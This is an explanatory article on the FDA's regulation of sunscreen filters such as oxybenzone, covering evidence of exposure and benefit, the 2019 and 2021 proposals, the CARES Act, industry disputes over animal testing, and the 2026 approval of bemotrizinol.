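Researchers can easily find people who have been exposed to oxybenzone. The National Toxicology Program cites an analysis of 10,232 urine samples from a US health survey, more than 96 percent of which contained measurable amounts. Average levels were 18 to 45 ng/mL in women and 9 to 17 ng/mL in men. Many researchers have therefore compared the health of people with high and low levels.

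Studies of oxybenzone exposure in people have had conflicting results. Philippat and colleagues (2012) found that women with more oxybenzone in their urine during pregnancy had heavier babies with larger heads. The FDA cited research that linked high levels in mothers to lower birth weight in girls and to higher birth weight and larger heads in boys. A systematic review of 29 studies by Suh (2020), which the TGA summarises, suggested that higher levels had no adverse effect on fertility, fetal growth or children's neurodevelopment, but some studies had found associations with thyroid hormone, testosterone, kidney function and the timing of puberty.

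Such associations are hard to interpret because people with more oxybenzone in their bodies also differ in other ways. In the US survey data, they were more often women and more often non-Hispanic white, probably because these groups use more sunscreen and cosmetics. They may also spend more time in the sun, have higher incomes or absorb other chemicals from the same cosmetics. Any of these could affect a baby's weight or a person's hormones, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

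The measurements are also rough. Oxybenzone leaves the body over days, so one urine sample mostly reflects recent use and may be a poor measure of exposure over a whole pregnancy. Because the kidneys remove oxybenzone from the blood, poor kidney function could even change the amount in urine, rather than the reverse.

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers decide who is exposed. In one, 32 healthy volunteers covered their bodies daily with a plain cream for a week and then with a cream containing 10 percent octinoxate, another of the twelve filters. Their levels of testosterone and two other reproductive hormones changed, but the researchers did not consider the changes biologically significant. A week is too short to show effects on fertility, puberty or cancer. Suh called for a long randomised trial of oxybenzone and octinoxate.

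### What decades of sales can settle

Long use has provided good evidence about skin reactions, but less of it came from adverse event reports than one might expect. The FDA searched its database and found only 31 allergic reactions to sunscreens containing oxybenzone between 1988 and 2011. Four were anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction. From 2001 to 2010, North American dermatologists patch-tested 23,908 patients and found 82 who reacted to oxybenzone. These patients already had suspected allergies, and a positive patch test is not the same as a reaction to a sunscreen. Still, most people who get a rash from sunscreen probably never report it to the FDA.

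Sunscreens usually contain several filters, so when someone reports a reaction, nobody can be sure which one caused it. Patch tests avoid this problem by testing one substance at a time. Clinical studies also found that the filter PABA caused skin reactions in perhaps 8 percent of people or more.

Neither method can detect a small increase in a common disease. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter raised its users' lifetime risk of some cancer from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. That would mean 50,000 extra cases among ten million regular users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 58,000 users and 58,000 non-users for most of their lives and know which filters each person had used. Reproductive effects are also hard to trace, because a man with a low sperm count is unlikely to suspect the sunscreen his mother used when she was pregnant.

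The FDA applied this reasoning to each filter in its 2019 rule. It decided that oxybenzone and avobenzone needed no more studies of skin irritation or allergy, but it asked for the missing studies of cancer and reproduction. Avobenzone already had adequate studies of fetal development in rats and rabbits, so the agency did not ask for more. It wanted the full range of tests for homosalate and octocrylene, including tests on human skin, because much less public data existed on them.

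The FDA's treatment of zinc oxide shows the limits of long use as evidence of safety. Parents have used zinc oxide on babies with nappy rash for many years, and the agency cited this as evidence that it does not irritate the skin. But the agency waived the cancer studies because zinc oxide hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin, not because of its long use.

### Evidence that sunscreen prevents cancer

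The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of daily sunscreen in Nambour, a town in subtropical Queensland, Australia. The trial ran from 1992 to 1996 and included 1,621 of the 2,095 residents whom researchers had randomly selected for a skin cancer study in 1986. *Associations of keratinocyte cancers with snp variants in the sonic hedgehog pathway*, a later genetic study of the same people, reports that dermatologists examined participants' whole bodies in 1992, 1994, 1996 and 2007, laboratories confirmed the diagnoses from tissue samples, and researchers searched pathology records for cancers found between examinations.

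The researchers randomly assigned participants to use an SPF 16 sunscreen every day or to keep using sunscreen as they chose. *Is There Truly No Benefit with Sunscreen Use and Basal Cell Carcinoma?*, a review of the evidence on the most common skin cancer, reports that 75 percent of the daily group applied the sunscreen to the head, neck, arms and hands at least three or four days a week. In the comparison group, 26 percent used sunscreen more than two days a week.

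Daily sunscreen use in a trial reduced squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that sometimes spreads, by almost 40 percent, according to *Protecting Against Sun Exposure*, an article for cancer clinicians. It made no significant difference to basal cell carcinoma. Ten years after the trial ended, researchers had found 11 new melanomas in the daily-use group and 22 in the comparison group.

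Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers, but the evidence on it is less certain because there were few cases. If the two groups were the same size, the counts give a 95 percent confidence interval from a 76 percent reduction in risk to a 3 percent increase. The best estimate is a halving of the risk, or about 14 fewer melanomas per 1,000 people. That number would be smaller where the sun is weaker, or among people whose skin burns less easily.

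The trial's design could have biased the results in either direction. Many people in the comparison group also used sunscreen, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit of sunscreen compared with using none. But there was no placebo lotion, so participants knew their group, and those in the daily group might have become more careful about the sun in other ways. The dermatologists did not know who was in which group, so group assignment could not have biased their diagnoses.

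Studies without random assignment are less informative. *Review of the Global Solar UV Index 2015 Workshop Report* describes four that tested whether regular sunscreen use was associated with melanoma risk. Two found no association, one found a lower risk with regular use, and one found a higher risk. People who burn easily or spend long hours outdoors have more reason to use sunscreen and also have a higher risk of melanoma, which could hide a benefit. The same report found good evidence from molecular studies that sunscreen prevents ultraviolet damage to DNA in skin cells. *Photoprotection for Skin Cancer*, a 2026 review of research published up to December 2025, calls the evidence that sunscreen prevents skin cancer "supportive but not conclusive".

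People who gave up sunscreen because of oxybenzone would therefore probably increase their risk of skin cancer, and there is no comparable estimate of how much harm they would avoid. But the Nambour trial compared regular use of sunscreen with occasional use, not one filter with another. It does not show that people need any of the twelve filters to get the benefit, since zinc oxide and titanium dioxide also protect the skin.

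## What the FDA proposed, what stayed on sale and how the public took it

In February 2019, the FDA proposed a rule covering the sixteen sunscreen filters in its 1999 monograph. It proposed to recognize only two of them, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, as GRASE. The table shows how the agency sorted all sixteen and the highest concentration the monograph allowed for each.

| Proposed status | Filters |
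|---|---|
| GRASE | Zinc oxide (25%), titanium dioxide (25%) |
| Not GRASE, because of safety problems | PABA (15%), trolamine salicylate (12%) |
| Not GRASE, because of missing data: fewer gaps | Oxybenzone (6%), avobenzone (3%) |
| Not GRASE, because of missing data: the largest gaps | Homosalate (15%), octocrylene (10%), sulisobenzone (10%), padimate O (8%), octinoxate (7.5%), octisalate (5%), meradimate (5%), ensulizole (4%), dioxybenzone (3%), cinoxate (3%) |

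The FDA found human absorption studies for only three of the ten filters in the last row: homosalate, octinoxate and octisalate. Most of those studies tested few people or applied the filter once to a small area of skin.

The case for zinc oxide and titanium dioxide rested mainly on their chemistry. Both are almost insoluble in water and body fluids, so hardly any gets through the skin. Gulson and colleagues tested this for zinc oxide by putting a stable isotope of zinc in sunscreen, so they could distinguish it from zinc already in the body. A little got in, but far less than people absorb from food. The body holds 2 to 2.5 grams of zinc and takes in about 15 milligrams a day from the diet. Titanium dioxide does not break down in the body, and titanium is inert enough for surgeons to implant. The FDA reached the same conclusion about the nanoparticle forms, which manufacturers use because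 larger particles leave a white film on the skin.

The FDA waived the cancer studies for both minerals and did not ask for a maximal usage trial of either. The titanium dioxide studies had tested products containing up to 10 percent, and the agency extended their results to 25 percent because the physical reasons for the lack of absorption did not depend on concentration. A filter could therefore qualify as GRASE without every test on the FDA's list, if other evidence already showed what the missing tests were meant to find out.

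### "Unsafe" and "not shown safe"

Trolamine salicylate releases salicylic acid, which is also the active part of aspirin and slows blood clotting. The FDA found two reports of serious clotting problems in people who had rubbed it on their skin. One was a surgical patient who had stopped taking aspirin two weeks before her operation, on her doctor's instructions, but kept using a trolamine salicylate cream on her arthritic knees. Four hours after surgery she was back in the operating room with heavy bleeding, and she lost more than 900 millilitres of blood. The other patient took warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. His blood normally took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to clot as a control sample. After he used the cream liberally on his neck and shoulders, it took 2.5 times as long, then returned to 1.3 times when he stopped.

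Both patients were using pain-relief creams, not sunscreens. But the directions on those creams limit use to the affected area, three or four times a day, for no more than seven days. The directions on sunscreens are to cover all exposed skin and reapply every two hours, with no end date. The FDA reasoned that someone who used trolamine salicylate as a sunscreen might absorb much more of it, perhaps while also taking aspirin or a similar painkiller. Two case reports would be weak evidence by themselves, but these were more convincing because doctors already knew what salicylic acid does to the blood and had seen the effects of overdoses.

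The main evidence against PABA was its high rate of skin reactions. Using a sunscreen with PABA can also make people allergic to chemicals with a similar structure, including sulfonamide antibiotics, thiazide diuretics (a common treatment for high blood pressure), some local anaesthetics and a widely used hair dye.

Like oxybenzone, PABA lacked adequate studies of skin cancer and of harm to reproduction. The FDA did not ask anyone to run them, saying that further testing would be "neither appropriate nor ethical" given what it already knew about the skin reactions.

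The FDA had evidence of people's exposure to oxybenzone and of its effects in animals, but without comparable measurements it could not calculate a margin of safety. In the fullest absorption study then available, 32 volunteers applied a cream with 10 percent oxybenzone once a day for four days. People who follow sunscreen labels reapply every two hours, and the volunteers' blood levels were still rising two hours after they applied the cream, so the study may have understated exposure from normal use. In the animal studies, researchers had fed oxybenzone to rats and mice or dissolved it in acetone and put it on their skin, and either method might have produced higher exposure than sunscreen does.

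The FDA also asked whether it should require more data on oxybenzone for children under two or tell parents not to use it on them, since mineral filters were available. A Swedish report had noted that children this young have not fully developed the enzymes thought to break down oxybenzone, so the chemical might build up in their bodies.

The categories reflect how much the FDA knew about each filter, not how dangerous it is. PABA's main harm is a rash, which a dermatologist can detect within days. If one of the twelve filters slightly raised the risk of cancer, it could do more damage than PABA and still be in the insufficient-data category, because nobody had run the study that would reveal it.

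It was also easy for the FDA to act against PABA and trolamine salicylate, because it had reviewed more than 700 sunscreen brands on the American market and found neither ingredient in use. Its decision therefore gives little indication of how it would treat a popular filter with equally bad results.

### The studies the FDA requested

The FDA's list of evidence for a typical filter had six parts:

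- **Skin safety.** Researchers test for irritation and allergy by putting patches of the filter on volunteers' skin. For allergy, they apply patches repeatedly over three weeks, wait 10 to 14 days and then apply one to a new area for 48 hours. Other tests add ultraviolet light, since some chemicals cause reactions only in the sun.
- **Absorption.** The FDA wanted a maximal usage trial. For oxybenzone, it also wanted measurements of the metabolites, some of which may have stronger hormonal effects than oxybenzone itself.
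- **Cancer.** Besides the two-year skin study, the agency wanted a second study of filters that reach the blood, in a different species and with exposure throughout the body.
- **Reproduction and development.** The FDA asked researchers to look for signs of hormonal disruption in these animal studies, such as changes in the genitals or in mating behaviour.
- **Blood levels in animals.** Researchers measure these during the other animal studies, so that toxicologists can compare a harmful exposure in rats with the exposure of sunscreen users.
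- **Reports of harm.** The FDA also considers adverse reactions that people have reported since the filter went on sale.

For the second cancer study, a company could choose a shorter test, usually six months long, in mice genetically altered to develop tumours more readily. If the mice developed no tumours, the result would probably count in the filter's favour. If they did, the company could not use the study to show that a lower dose was safe, because this kind of test does not provide the figures needed to calculate a margin of safety.

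Because the filters had been on the market for so long, the FDA did not ask for the full set of animal studies, on how a drug acts and what it damages, that a company must submit for a new skin medicine for long-term use. It still asked for much the same human studies as it would for a new medicine.

The FDA expected the same evidence for eight other filters that companies had applied to add to the American list. These had reached the American market too late for the original review, or had never been sold there as non-prescription drugs. FDA's *Proposed Order (OTC000008)* (2021) confirmed that a company could not sell a sunscreen with any of the eight unless the FDA approved the product or found the filter GRASE. Missing data therefore kept these eight out of ordinary sunscreens, while the twelve older filters stayed in because they were already on sale when the FDA asked for the evidence.

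### From enforcement discretion to GRASE by law

When the FDA published its proposal in 2019, the 1999 monograph had still not taken effect. Manufacturers were selling sunscreen under an enforcement policy that the agency had drafted in 2011 and finalized in May 2018. The FDA said it generally would not object to the sale of a sunscreen it had not individually approved if the product contained only filters and combinations on the 1999 list, avoided certain claims and followed the rules on testing, labelling and reporting adverse events. It kept the right to act against a potential health hazard. In the 2019 proposal, the FDA said this policy would continue for the twelve filters while companies produced the data and the agency reviewed them.

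The FDA proposed that its final rule take effect on 26 November 2019, the deadline in the Sunscreen Innovation Act, with another year for companies to comply. It missed that date, and four months later Congress changed the law.

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, created what the FDA calls a "deemed final order" for sunscreen. The order combines the 1999 list of filters with labelling and effectiveness rules from 2011. Under it, a sunscreen that contains any of the sixteen filters and meets the other requirements counts as "generally recognized as safe and effective" (GRASE). There was no public comment period because the order came directly from Congress.

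The sixteen included PABA and trolamine salicylate. Both became GRASE by law within thirteen months of the FDA's proposal to exclude them as unsafe, because Congress adopted the 1999 list as it stood, without reviewing each ingredient. Congress also set no upper limit on SPF, although the FDA had proposed in 2019 to cap labeled SPF at 60+.

The change gave manufacturers a much firmer legal position. Under the old policy, they depended on the FDA's stated intention not to act against them, which it could revise. The CARES Act made a sunscreen with oxybenzone lawful as long as it met the order's conditions. The FDA withdrew its enforcement policy, which was no longer needed. Judge Sirica had ruled in 1979 that the agency could not create a legal status between GRASE and unapproved for products with too little data. Congress avoided the problem by classifying all of the filters as GRASE.

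However, the Act supplied none of the missing evidence and did not change the scientific test for GRASE. The FDA later proposed that the deemed order's conditions do not ensure that sunscreens meet that test. Oxybenzone has therefore been GRASE by statute since March 2020, while the FDA's published position is that there is too little data to call it GRASE.

Congress told the FDA to propose a revised order by 27 September 2021. The agency did so on 24 September, repeating its 2019 proposals with minor changes. It said its two absorption trials, published since those proposals, "reinforced the need" for the data. The public had 45 days to comment, and the agency said it would also consider comments sent in 2019.

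The Act set no deadline for the FDA to finalize the proposal. According to the agency's questions and answers, a final order can't take effect until at least a year after the FDA issues it. A manufacturer of an oxybenzone sunscreen would have at least that much notice before it had to change the formula, seek individual approval or stop selling the product.

The same process can move quickly. On 11 December 2025, the FDA proposed adding bemotrizinol, and it took comments until 26 January (Werner, Roberson and colleagues, 2025, *FDA Proposes First New Sunscreen Ingredient in Decades*). The agency announced its final decision on 9 June 2026, six months after the proposal. That order concerned one new ingredient, whereas the 2021 proposal covers sixteen old ones as well as SPF limits, sprays, powders and labels.

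The bemotrizinol order treats the two groups of doubtful filters differently. Manufacturers may combine the new filter with other permitted filters, including oxybenzone and the eleven others that lack data, but not with PABA or trolamine salicylate, according to Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026).

On 10 September 2026, more than seven years after it first proposed to sort the sixteen filters, the FDA finalized the first part of its 2021 proposal by removing PABA and trolamine salicylate from the monograph. Vaibhavi M. (2026), in *FDA Removes PABA and Trolamine Salicylate from OTC Sunscreen Monograph*, reported that the agency still knew of no product on the American market that contained either one. The twelve filters with missing data remained in the monograph.

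### The terms for postponing a decision

In 2019, the FDA recognized that the studies would take much longer than the 90-day comment period, so it offered to consider postponing its decision on a filter if someone asked within that period. It received a request covering eight of the twelve filters: avobenzone, ensulizole, homosalate, meradimate, octinoxate, octisalate, octocrylene and oxybenzone. The request did not include cinoxate, dioxybenzone, padimate O or sulisobenzone.

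Under the 2021 proposal, the FDA would decide on a filter's status once the evidence was sufficient. If questions remained when the comment period closed, the agency was prepared to defer its decision for up to a year, as long as it had satisfactory signs of "timely and diligent progress" on the studies. It could extend the deferral if the work continued to go well. If the studies stalled or looked unproductive, it expected to issue a final order after the first deferral.

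The FDA has already said that the existing data are insufficient to support GRASE status, so a final order without new data would presumably go against the filter. Companies would then need approval for each sunscreen that contained it. In theory, this gives the filter's makers a strong reason to do the research, because they lose their market if they produce no new data.

Nothing in the terms forces the FDA to carry out its threat. The agency didn't specify how many studies must be under way after a year, who has to pay for them or how many extensions a filter can have. It decides what counts as satisfactory progress, and it wrote only that it "expects" to proceed if progress stops. The scheme that Judge Sirica struck down, by contrast, had an automatic penalty for missing the date to begin testing.

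The deemed order lets every product stay on sale until the FDA decides, so manufacturers lose nothing if the decision is late. The FDA has also issued no final order on the four filters that the request left out, although by its own terms it had less reason to wait for them. Most of the requested data on the other eight had not arrived by 2026 either.

### What the FDA told the public

The agency had to explain why it still let people put an ingredient on their children when it would not call that ingredient safe. In both 2019 and 2021, it said its proposal was a request for more information about the twelve filters, not a conclusion that they were unsafe. It advised people to keep protecting themselves from the sun with clothing, shade and a broad-spectrum sunscreen of SPF 15 or higher.

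This was a fair account of the evidence. Sunscreen has a demonstrated benefit, and nobody has shown that the twelve filters harm their users. If the FDA had told people to avoid these filters, some people might have stopped using sunscreen altogether.

But the FDA gave no yes or no answer on a choice that many shoppers faced, which was whether to use only sunscreens with zinc oxide or titanium dioxide. Its questions and answers page raises the question, and the FDA replies by repeating that the other filters have not been found unsafe and that sun protection is important. It suggests that pregnant women, and anyone worried about using sunscreen on infants or children, ask a health professional, who would have had the same incomplete data.

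In its economic analysis of the 2019 rule, the FDA counted "less exposure" to filters with open safety questions as a benefit to consumers. It estimated the reduction at about 51 million ounces of sunscreen a year, with a range of 19 to 83 million. It did not estimate how many illnesses this would prevent, which would have required knowing whether the filters cause any. The agency put the benefits it could express in money at about $0.9 million a year and the costs to industry at about $48 million, including studies, new formulas and new labels.

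The FDA also proposed putting the list of active ingredients on the front of the bottle, because published studies had found that many shoppers never turn the bottle round to read it. The agency said this would help people select or avoid a product. A parent could then have spotted oxybenzone at a glance and avoided it, without any advice from the agency about whether to do so. The label rules are among the parts of the proposal that the FDA has not finalized.

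A cautious parent could reasonably conclude from this that a mineral sunscreen was the better choice, since it protects the skin and the FDA considers its safety established. The agency could have said so without calling the other filters dangerous, but it might have worried that people who dislike mineral sunscreens would hear this as a warning and use no sunscreen. AP's *FDA OKs first new sunscreen ingredient in more than 25 years* (2026) mentions one reason people dislike them, the white streaks they can leave.

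### How consumers and sellers reacted

The earlier decline of PABA shows what can happen when a filter gets a bad reputation. According to the FDA's 2019 account, manufacturers began to advertise sunscreens as "PABA-free" after PABA was found to cause skin allergies. The use of oxybenzone grew through the early 1990s until it had replaced PABA. Allergies were only part of the reason, since PABA also stained clothes and oxybenzone protected better against UVA. PABA had disappeared from the market decades before the FDA took it off the list, and many people had switched from a filter with a known and visible problem to one that nobody had yet tested for cancer risk.

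By 2019, some governments had already acted against oxybenzone to protect coral reefs. Hawaii's Act 104, signed in July 2018, banned the non-prescription sale of sunscreens containing oxybenzone or octinoxate from January 2021. The law came seven months before the FDA's proposal and ten months before the first absorption trial, so neither could have caused it. The ban is not evidence of whether the filters are safe for people, which was the subject of the FDA's review.

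Shoppers may not separate the health and environmental concerns about oxybenzone. Someone who buys a lotion without it may be worried about hormones or coral, or may have just picked up the nearest bottle. A manufacturer that drops oxybenzone can sell the new formula in Hawaii and also appeal to customers who have read about the blood tests. A fall in oxybenzone sales after 2019 would therefore not by itself show that people were responding to the FDA.

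In July 2021, two months before the FDA published its proposal, Johnson & Johnson recalled several Neutrogena and Aveeno aerosol sunscreens after finding benzene, which causes cancer, in some of them. Customers sued. Benzene was a contaminant, not one of the filters, so the lawsuits had nothing to do with the missing data on oxybenzone or avobenzone, but they put "sunscreen" and "cancer" in the same headlines. If a survey had found less trust in sunscreen at the end of 2021, it would have been hard to tell whether the benzene scare or the FDA's proposal was responsible.

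To measure the effect of the FDA's announcements, researchers would need sales figures for each filter from well before February 2019. They could then compare states that had reef laws with states that did not, and look for changes after the proposal and after each absorption trial. They would also need to know whether people who gave up one filter switched to another sunscreen or stopped using it altogether, because the health effects would be very different.

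The 2021 proposal drew more than 15,000 comments, according to Vaibhavi M., which is the clearest sign of public interest. Many raised points that the FDA's scientists had to review before the agency could finalize the rest of the proposal. But commenters are not a random sample of sunscreen users, and the count does not show how many wanted the filters removed and how many wanted them left alone.

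Some critics wanted the FDA to be stricter about old filters and quicker to admit new ones. The Environmental Working Group, an American advocacy organization, had pressed for both for years. When the agency added bemotrizinol in June 2026, the group's David Andrews told AP that Americans had been using "outdated sunscreen tech" while other countries moved ahead. Bemotrizinol protects against UVA and UVB without leaving white streaks, so it could give another option to people who distrust oxybenzone and dislike mineral sunscreens. The Dutch manufacturer DSM has the exclusive right to sell the filter in the United States for the first 18 months.

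## Why most of the requested evidence did not arrive

On 26 June 2019, the sunscreen makers' two trade associations, the Personal Care Products Council and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, asked the FDA to postpone its decision on eight filters. They said in their letter, *Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (2019), that member companies intended to identify existing data and generate new data to show that all eight were generally recognized as safe and effective (GRASE). By 2026 most of the requested studies had not reached the FDA. The companies objected to the agency's insistence on animal tests. They also had little to gain from paying for the research, because they could sell the filters without it.

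### The work plan and the consortium

The FDA wanted a work plan from the industry before it agreed to defer rulemaking, and it set a deadline of 3 September 2019 for a draft, according to HBW Insight's trade news article *FDA Needs Industry Work Plan Before Granting Sunscreen Ingredient Rulemaking Deferrals*. PCPC submitted an initial plan that year. It also ran a Sunscreen Consortium of more than 20 manufacturers and ingredient suppliers, which let them share the work and the cost. When the FDA repeated its proposals in September 2021, PCPC and CHPA (2021) said their members remained committed to demonstrating the safety of the same eight filters.

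The FDA's *Sunscreen Meetings*, a public list of meetings and related documents, gives an outline of the talks:

- **November 2019.** The FDA agreed to a public meeting with PCPC on the draft plan and sent preliminary comments. PCPC asked for a postponement twice, and the list includes no minutes.
- **March 2021.** PCPC requested another meeting. The FDA first granted the request, then found it unacceptable as a formal meeting request, and the meeting did not take place.
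- **March and August 2023.** The two sides met twice. The FDA sent comments before each meeting and PCPC replied to them.
- **After the August meeting.** PCPC withdrew from the OTC Sunscreen Industry Working Group. A firm named Integral submitted a safety work plan for the active ingredients, and it also withdrew. The FDA sent two letters of advice to the law firm Covington & Burling, which withdrew too, and another to CHPA, which replied.

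As of August 2026, the FDA's list showed no meeting with PCPC or CHPA after August 2023. The only later entries were listening sessions with dermatologists and advocacy groups, the last in November 2024.

The consortium had also stopped work on the data. HBW Insight's *Sunscreen Consortium Breakdown Puts Future Of UV Filters In Doubt* reported that the companies cited concern over the animal tests, and warned that the older filters might not attract the necessary investment unless companies shared the costs. By then the consortium covered seven filters, probably the original eight without meradimate, since the FDA named the other seven in a 2025 statement about widely used ingredients.

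The companies did submit some evidence. The Personal Care Products Council (PCPC) says it submitted studies on human skin in 2020. The FDA later released its correspondence with the industry, which People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a group that campaigns against animal testing, described in a press release. According to that release, *FDA Steps Back in Time in Push to Test Sunscreens on Animals* (2024), companies had sent the agency extensive existing data on each filter and proposed ways to answer further questions without animals. PETA is partisan, but PCPC similarly reports that in 2023 the FDA insisted on extensive new tests on both people and animals. Neither PCPC's timeline nor the FDA's list mentions a new cancer or reproductive study in animals, or a maximal usage trial run by the manufacturers, for any of the eight filters.

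More of the industry's evidence appeared in journals in 2025. PETA (2025) cited four papers in a letter to the FDA's commissioner and said some of the findings had reached the agency years before publication. Two of the papers review the safety data on avobenzone and ensulizole. Their lead author, Kimberly Norman, is PCPC's senior director of safety and regulatory toxicology. She told CosmeticsDesign (*‘Avobenzone is safe,’ says toxicology assessment*, 2025) that the avobenzone review "further validates" the filter's role in sunscreens. Publishing the data helps because a GRASE finding depends on public evidence, but a review can't replace the missing two-year cancer study. The other two papers concern benzophenone-4, also called sulisobenzone, one of the four filters the industry left out of its request for more time.

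### The dispute over animal tests

The industry had objected to the tests from the start. In response to the 2019 proposal, the two associations complained that the FDA had failed to use existing safety data or consider newer methods for some effects, and had underestimated the cost of testing, as Cosmetics & Toiletries' *Personal Care Products Council (PCPC) Sounds Off on US FDA's Sunscreen Proposals* reported. They also feared that the announcement would discourage people from using sunscreen.

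The industry and PETA point out that people in many countries have used these filters for decades and that regulators elsewhere accept them on the existing data. They also propose an alternative to the animal tests. Researchers would first find out how much of a filter reaches the body's tissues, either by measuring it in blood, as in a maximal usage trial, or by estimating it with a physiologically based kinetic model, which uses equations to describe how a chemical enters the body, moves between organs and leaves. They would then expose human cells to the filter and look for the lowest concentration that changes how the cells behave, for example by activating a hormone receptor. If the concentration in people is far below that level, the filter is unlikely to have the effect. The papers on benzophenone-4 are case studies of this approach.

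The critics also object to the animal tests. PETA estimates that they would take at least a decade and kill more than 24,000 animals, based on at least 2,000 for each of the twelve filters. The total would be about 16,000 if companies tested only the eight filters in their request, and lower if they already had some of the studies. PETA also argues that the results often fail to predict what happens in people.

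The FDA replies that people use sunscreen every day for most of their lives, so it needs to know about harms that take years to develop. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Encourages Development of New, Reliable Alternatives to Animal Testing in Sunscreen*, set out the agency's position in 2025, when he was director of its drug centre. He listed the animal tests that it does not request for sunscreen:

- tests of individual products, since companies can rely on the studies of the active ingredient,
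- tests in dogs, monkeys or other large species,
- general toxicity studies lasting one, three or six months in rats or mice,
- the fertility and second cancer studies that it waives for filters with low absorption and few other signs of trouble.

The last exemption is of little use to the makers of the most common filters, since all six filters tested in the FDA's second absorption trial exceeded the waiver threshold.

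According to HBW Insight, another senior official, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in 2025 that animal tests were still necessary for assessing systemic effects, meaning effects inside the body, away from the skin. There is good reason to think so, because a laboratory test on cells usually covers one type of cell for a few hours or days and detects the kinds of change researchers have chosen to look for. Whether a chemical causes cancer may depend on what the liver turns it into, how long it stays in the body and how several organs respond over years. A rat has a liver, hormones and an immune system, and pathologists can examine all of its tissues for unexpected damage.

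The research on oxybenzone partly supports both sides. The National Toxicology Program's rat studies did not confirm the hormonal effects that cell tests had suggested, but they found slower growth and kidney damage, which a hormone receptor test would have missed. But the program's two-year cancer study in rats was inconclusive, so the FDA could wait years for similar studies of homosalate or octocrylene and still get no clear answer.

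The FDA has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether current substitutes can replace the cancer and reproductive studies it requested. Finding that the level of a filter in people is far below the level that affects cells is reassuring about the effects researchers tested for, but it is much weaker evidence about other effects. The agency requested the studies because it did not know what the filters might do.

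### Who pays to test a shared ingredient

No company owns oxybenzone or avobenzone. If one manufacturer paid for the studies and the FDA found the filter GRASE, every competitor could use it on the same terms. The manufacturer could not keep the results to itself either. HBW Insight's *Sunscreen Industry Faces Major Challenge In GRASE Push* reports that under the old monograph process, companies had no way to show the FDA unpublished studies in confidence, even to ask whether they would be useful. The CARES Act still requires the agency to publish most of what companies submit, though it exempts raw datasets and most information about manufacturing quality.

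In testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, Carl D'Ruiz, a former chair of the consortium, estimated that bringing a new filter to the American market costs about $18.5 million, and said that companies that had contributed nothing could then get a "free ride" (D'Ruiz, 2025, *Examining the FDA's Regulation of Over-the-Counter Monograph Drugs*). He was asking Congress for better data protection on behalf of his employer, DSM-Firmenich, which supplies filters to nearly every American sunscreen maker and was seeking approval for bemotrizinol. The company stood to gain from that protection, but free riding is a worse problem for the older filters, because competitors already sell them.

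Suppose the studies of one older filter also cost $18.5 million and twenty companies split the bill equally. Each would pay $925,000. A company that dropped out would save its share, while the other nineteen would each pay about $49,000 more. If they finished the studies, the company that left could keep selling the filter. If ten companies left, the rest would each pay $1.85 million and have more reason to leave too. For seven filters, the total would be about $130 million. The real cost could be lower, because the FDA is not asking for new proof that these filters work, or higher, because filters that reach the blood need more animal studies.

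A consortium can solve this problem if its members trust one another to stay, but they also need a reason to want the results. The sellers of an existing filter had little to gain from the studies, since good results would only let them keep a market they already had. They could lose that market and face lawsuits from customers if the studies found tumours. The CARES Act kept their products lawful without the studies, and the FDA had no deadline for changing that.

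Manufacturers also had reason to doubt that the FDA would remove a filter if work on the data stopped. Removing all twelve would have left Americans with only mineral sunscreens, and the agency had not acted against even the four filters for which the industry had requested no delay.

It is hard to tell how much the animal tests mattered compared with these incentives. The companies blamed the tests, and a firm that promises its customers not to test on animals would do itself real harm by running them. But the FDA also wanted maximal usage trials, which use human volunteers and which PETA itself recommends. If animal testing had been the only obstacle, manufacturers could have run those trials. They may have seen no point, since a filter with good human data and no animal data would still not be GRASE, and a high blood level would have strengthened the FDA's case for more animal studies.

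### How bemotrizinol got through

Bemotrizinol provides a partial test of these explanations, because its maker faced the same demand for animal studies but had much more to gain from meeting it.

| | Older filters such as oxybenzone | Bemotrizinol |
|---|---|---|
| Sales before the FDA decides | Lawful | No lawful American sales |
| Cost of delay to the seller | None, since sales continue | Lost American sales |
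| Reward for a favourable decision | Every company keeps its existing market | DSM and its licensees alone may sell it for 18 months |
| Cost of an unfavourable decision | Loss of existing sales | No existing American sales to lose |

DSM submitted animal studies even though its manager was telling Congress that such tests were outdated. PETA complained that DSM had conducted studies for the FDA that no other regulator considered necessary. So a company that objected to the tests could still run them if it expected to gain a new market.

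The 18 months of exclusive sales cannot fully explain why DSM decided to study its filter. The company met the FDA in June 2019 to discuss its study plans, nine months before the CARES Act created that reward. Access to a market that had been closed to the filter was probably reason enough to start.

The last stage was fairly quick, taking about 21 months. DSM filed its request in September 2024, and the FDA proposed to accept it in December 2025 and issued its final order in June 2026. The order took effect on 9 August, so DSM's exclusive period should end in about February 2028. The FDA and the industry have also agreed review timelines for company requests under a user-fee programme, whereas the 2021 proposal on the older filters has no deadline.

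Bemotrizinol had been pending at the FDA for about twenty years. Companies abroad have sold it since about 2000. D'Ruiz dates the first American application to 2005, while the FDA's *Scientific Review Supporting Proposed Administrative Order* (2025) gives 2006. The agency sent its list of missing data to Ciba Specialty Chemicals in November 2014. Another chemical company, BASF, met the FDA about the filter in 2015 and requested a further meeting in 2017, according to an older version of the FDA's meeting list, *Sunscreen meetings*. DSM then took more than five years after its 2019 meeting to submit a complete request. Even after that, it had to repeat its effectiveness studies because the first two had not followed the American test method.

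The skin absorbed much less bemotrizinol than it did the older filters. In DSM's main trial, 162 adults each used one of three products containing 6 percent bemotrizinol. Staff applied the products as thickly, as widely and as often as in the FDA's pilot trial. Of the 3,722 blood samples, 68.6 percent were below 0.1 ng/mL, the lowest concentration the laboratory could measure. Only 113, or 3 percent, reached the waiver threshold of 0.5 ng/mL.

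These samples came from 68 people, 42 percent of the volunteers, and more than half of the 68 reached the threshold in only one sample. Four samples were far higher, at 10.5 to 17.4 ng/mL. The FDA treated them as outliers because there was no pattern of high readings just before or after. The average level stayed below 0.5 ng/mL throughout the trial even when the agency included these four.

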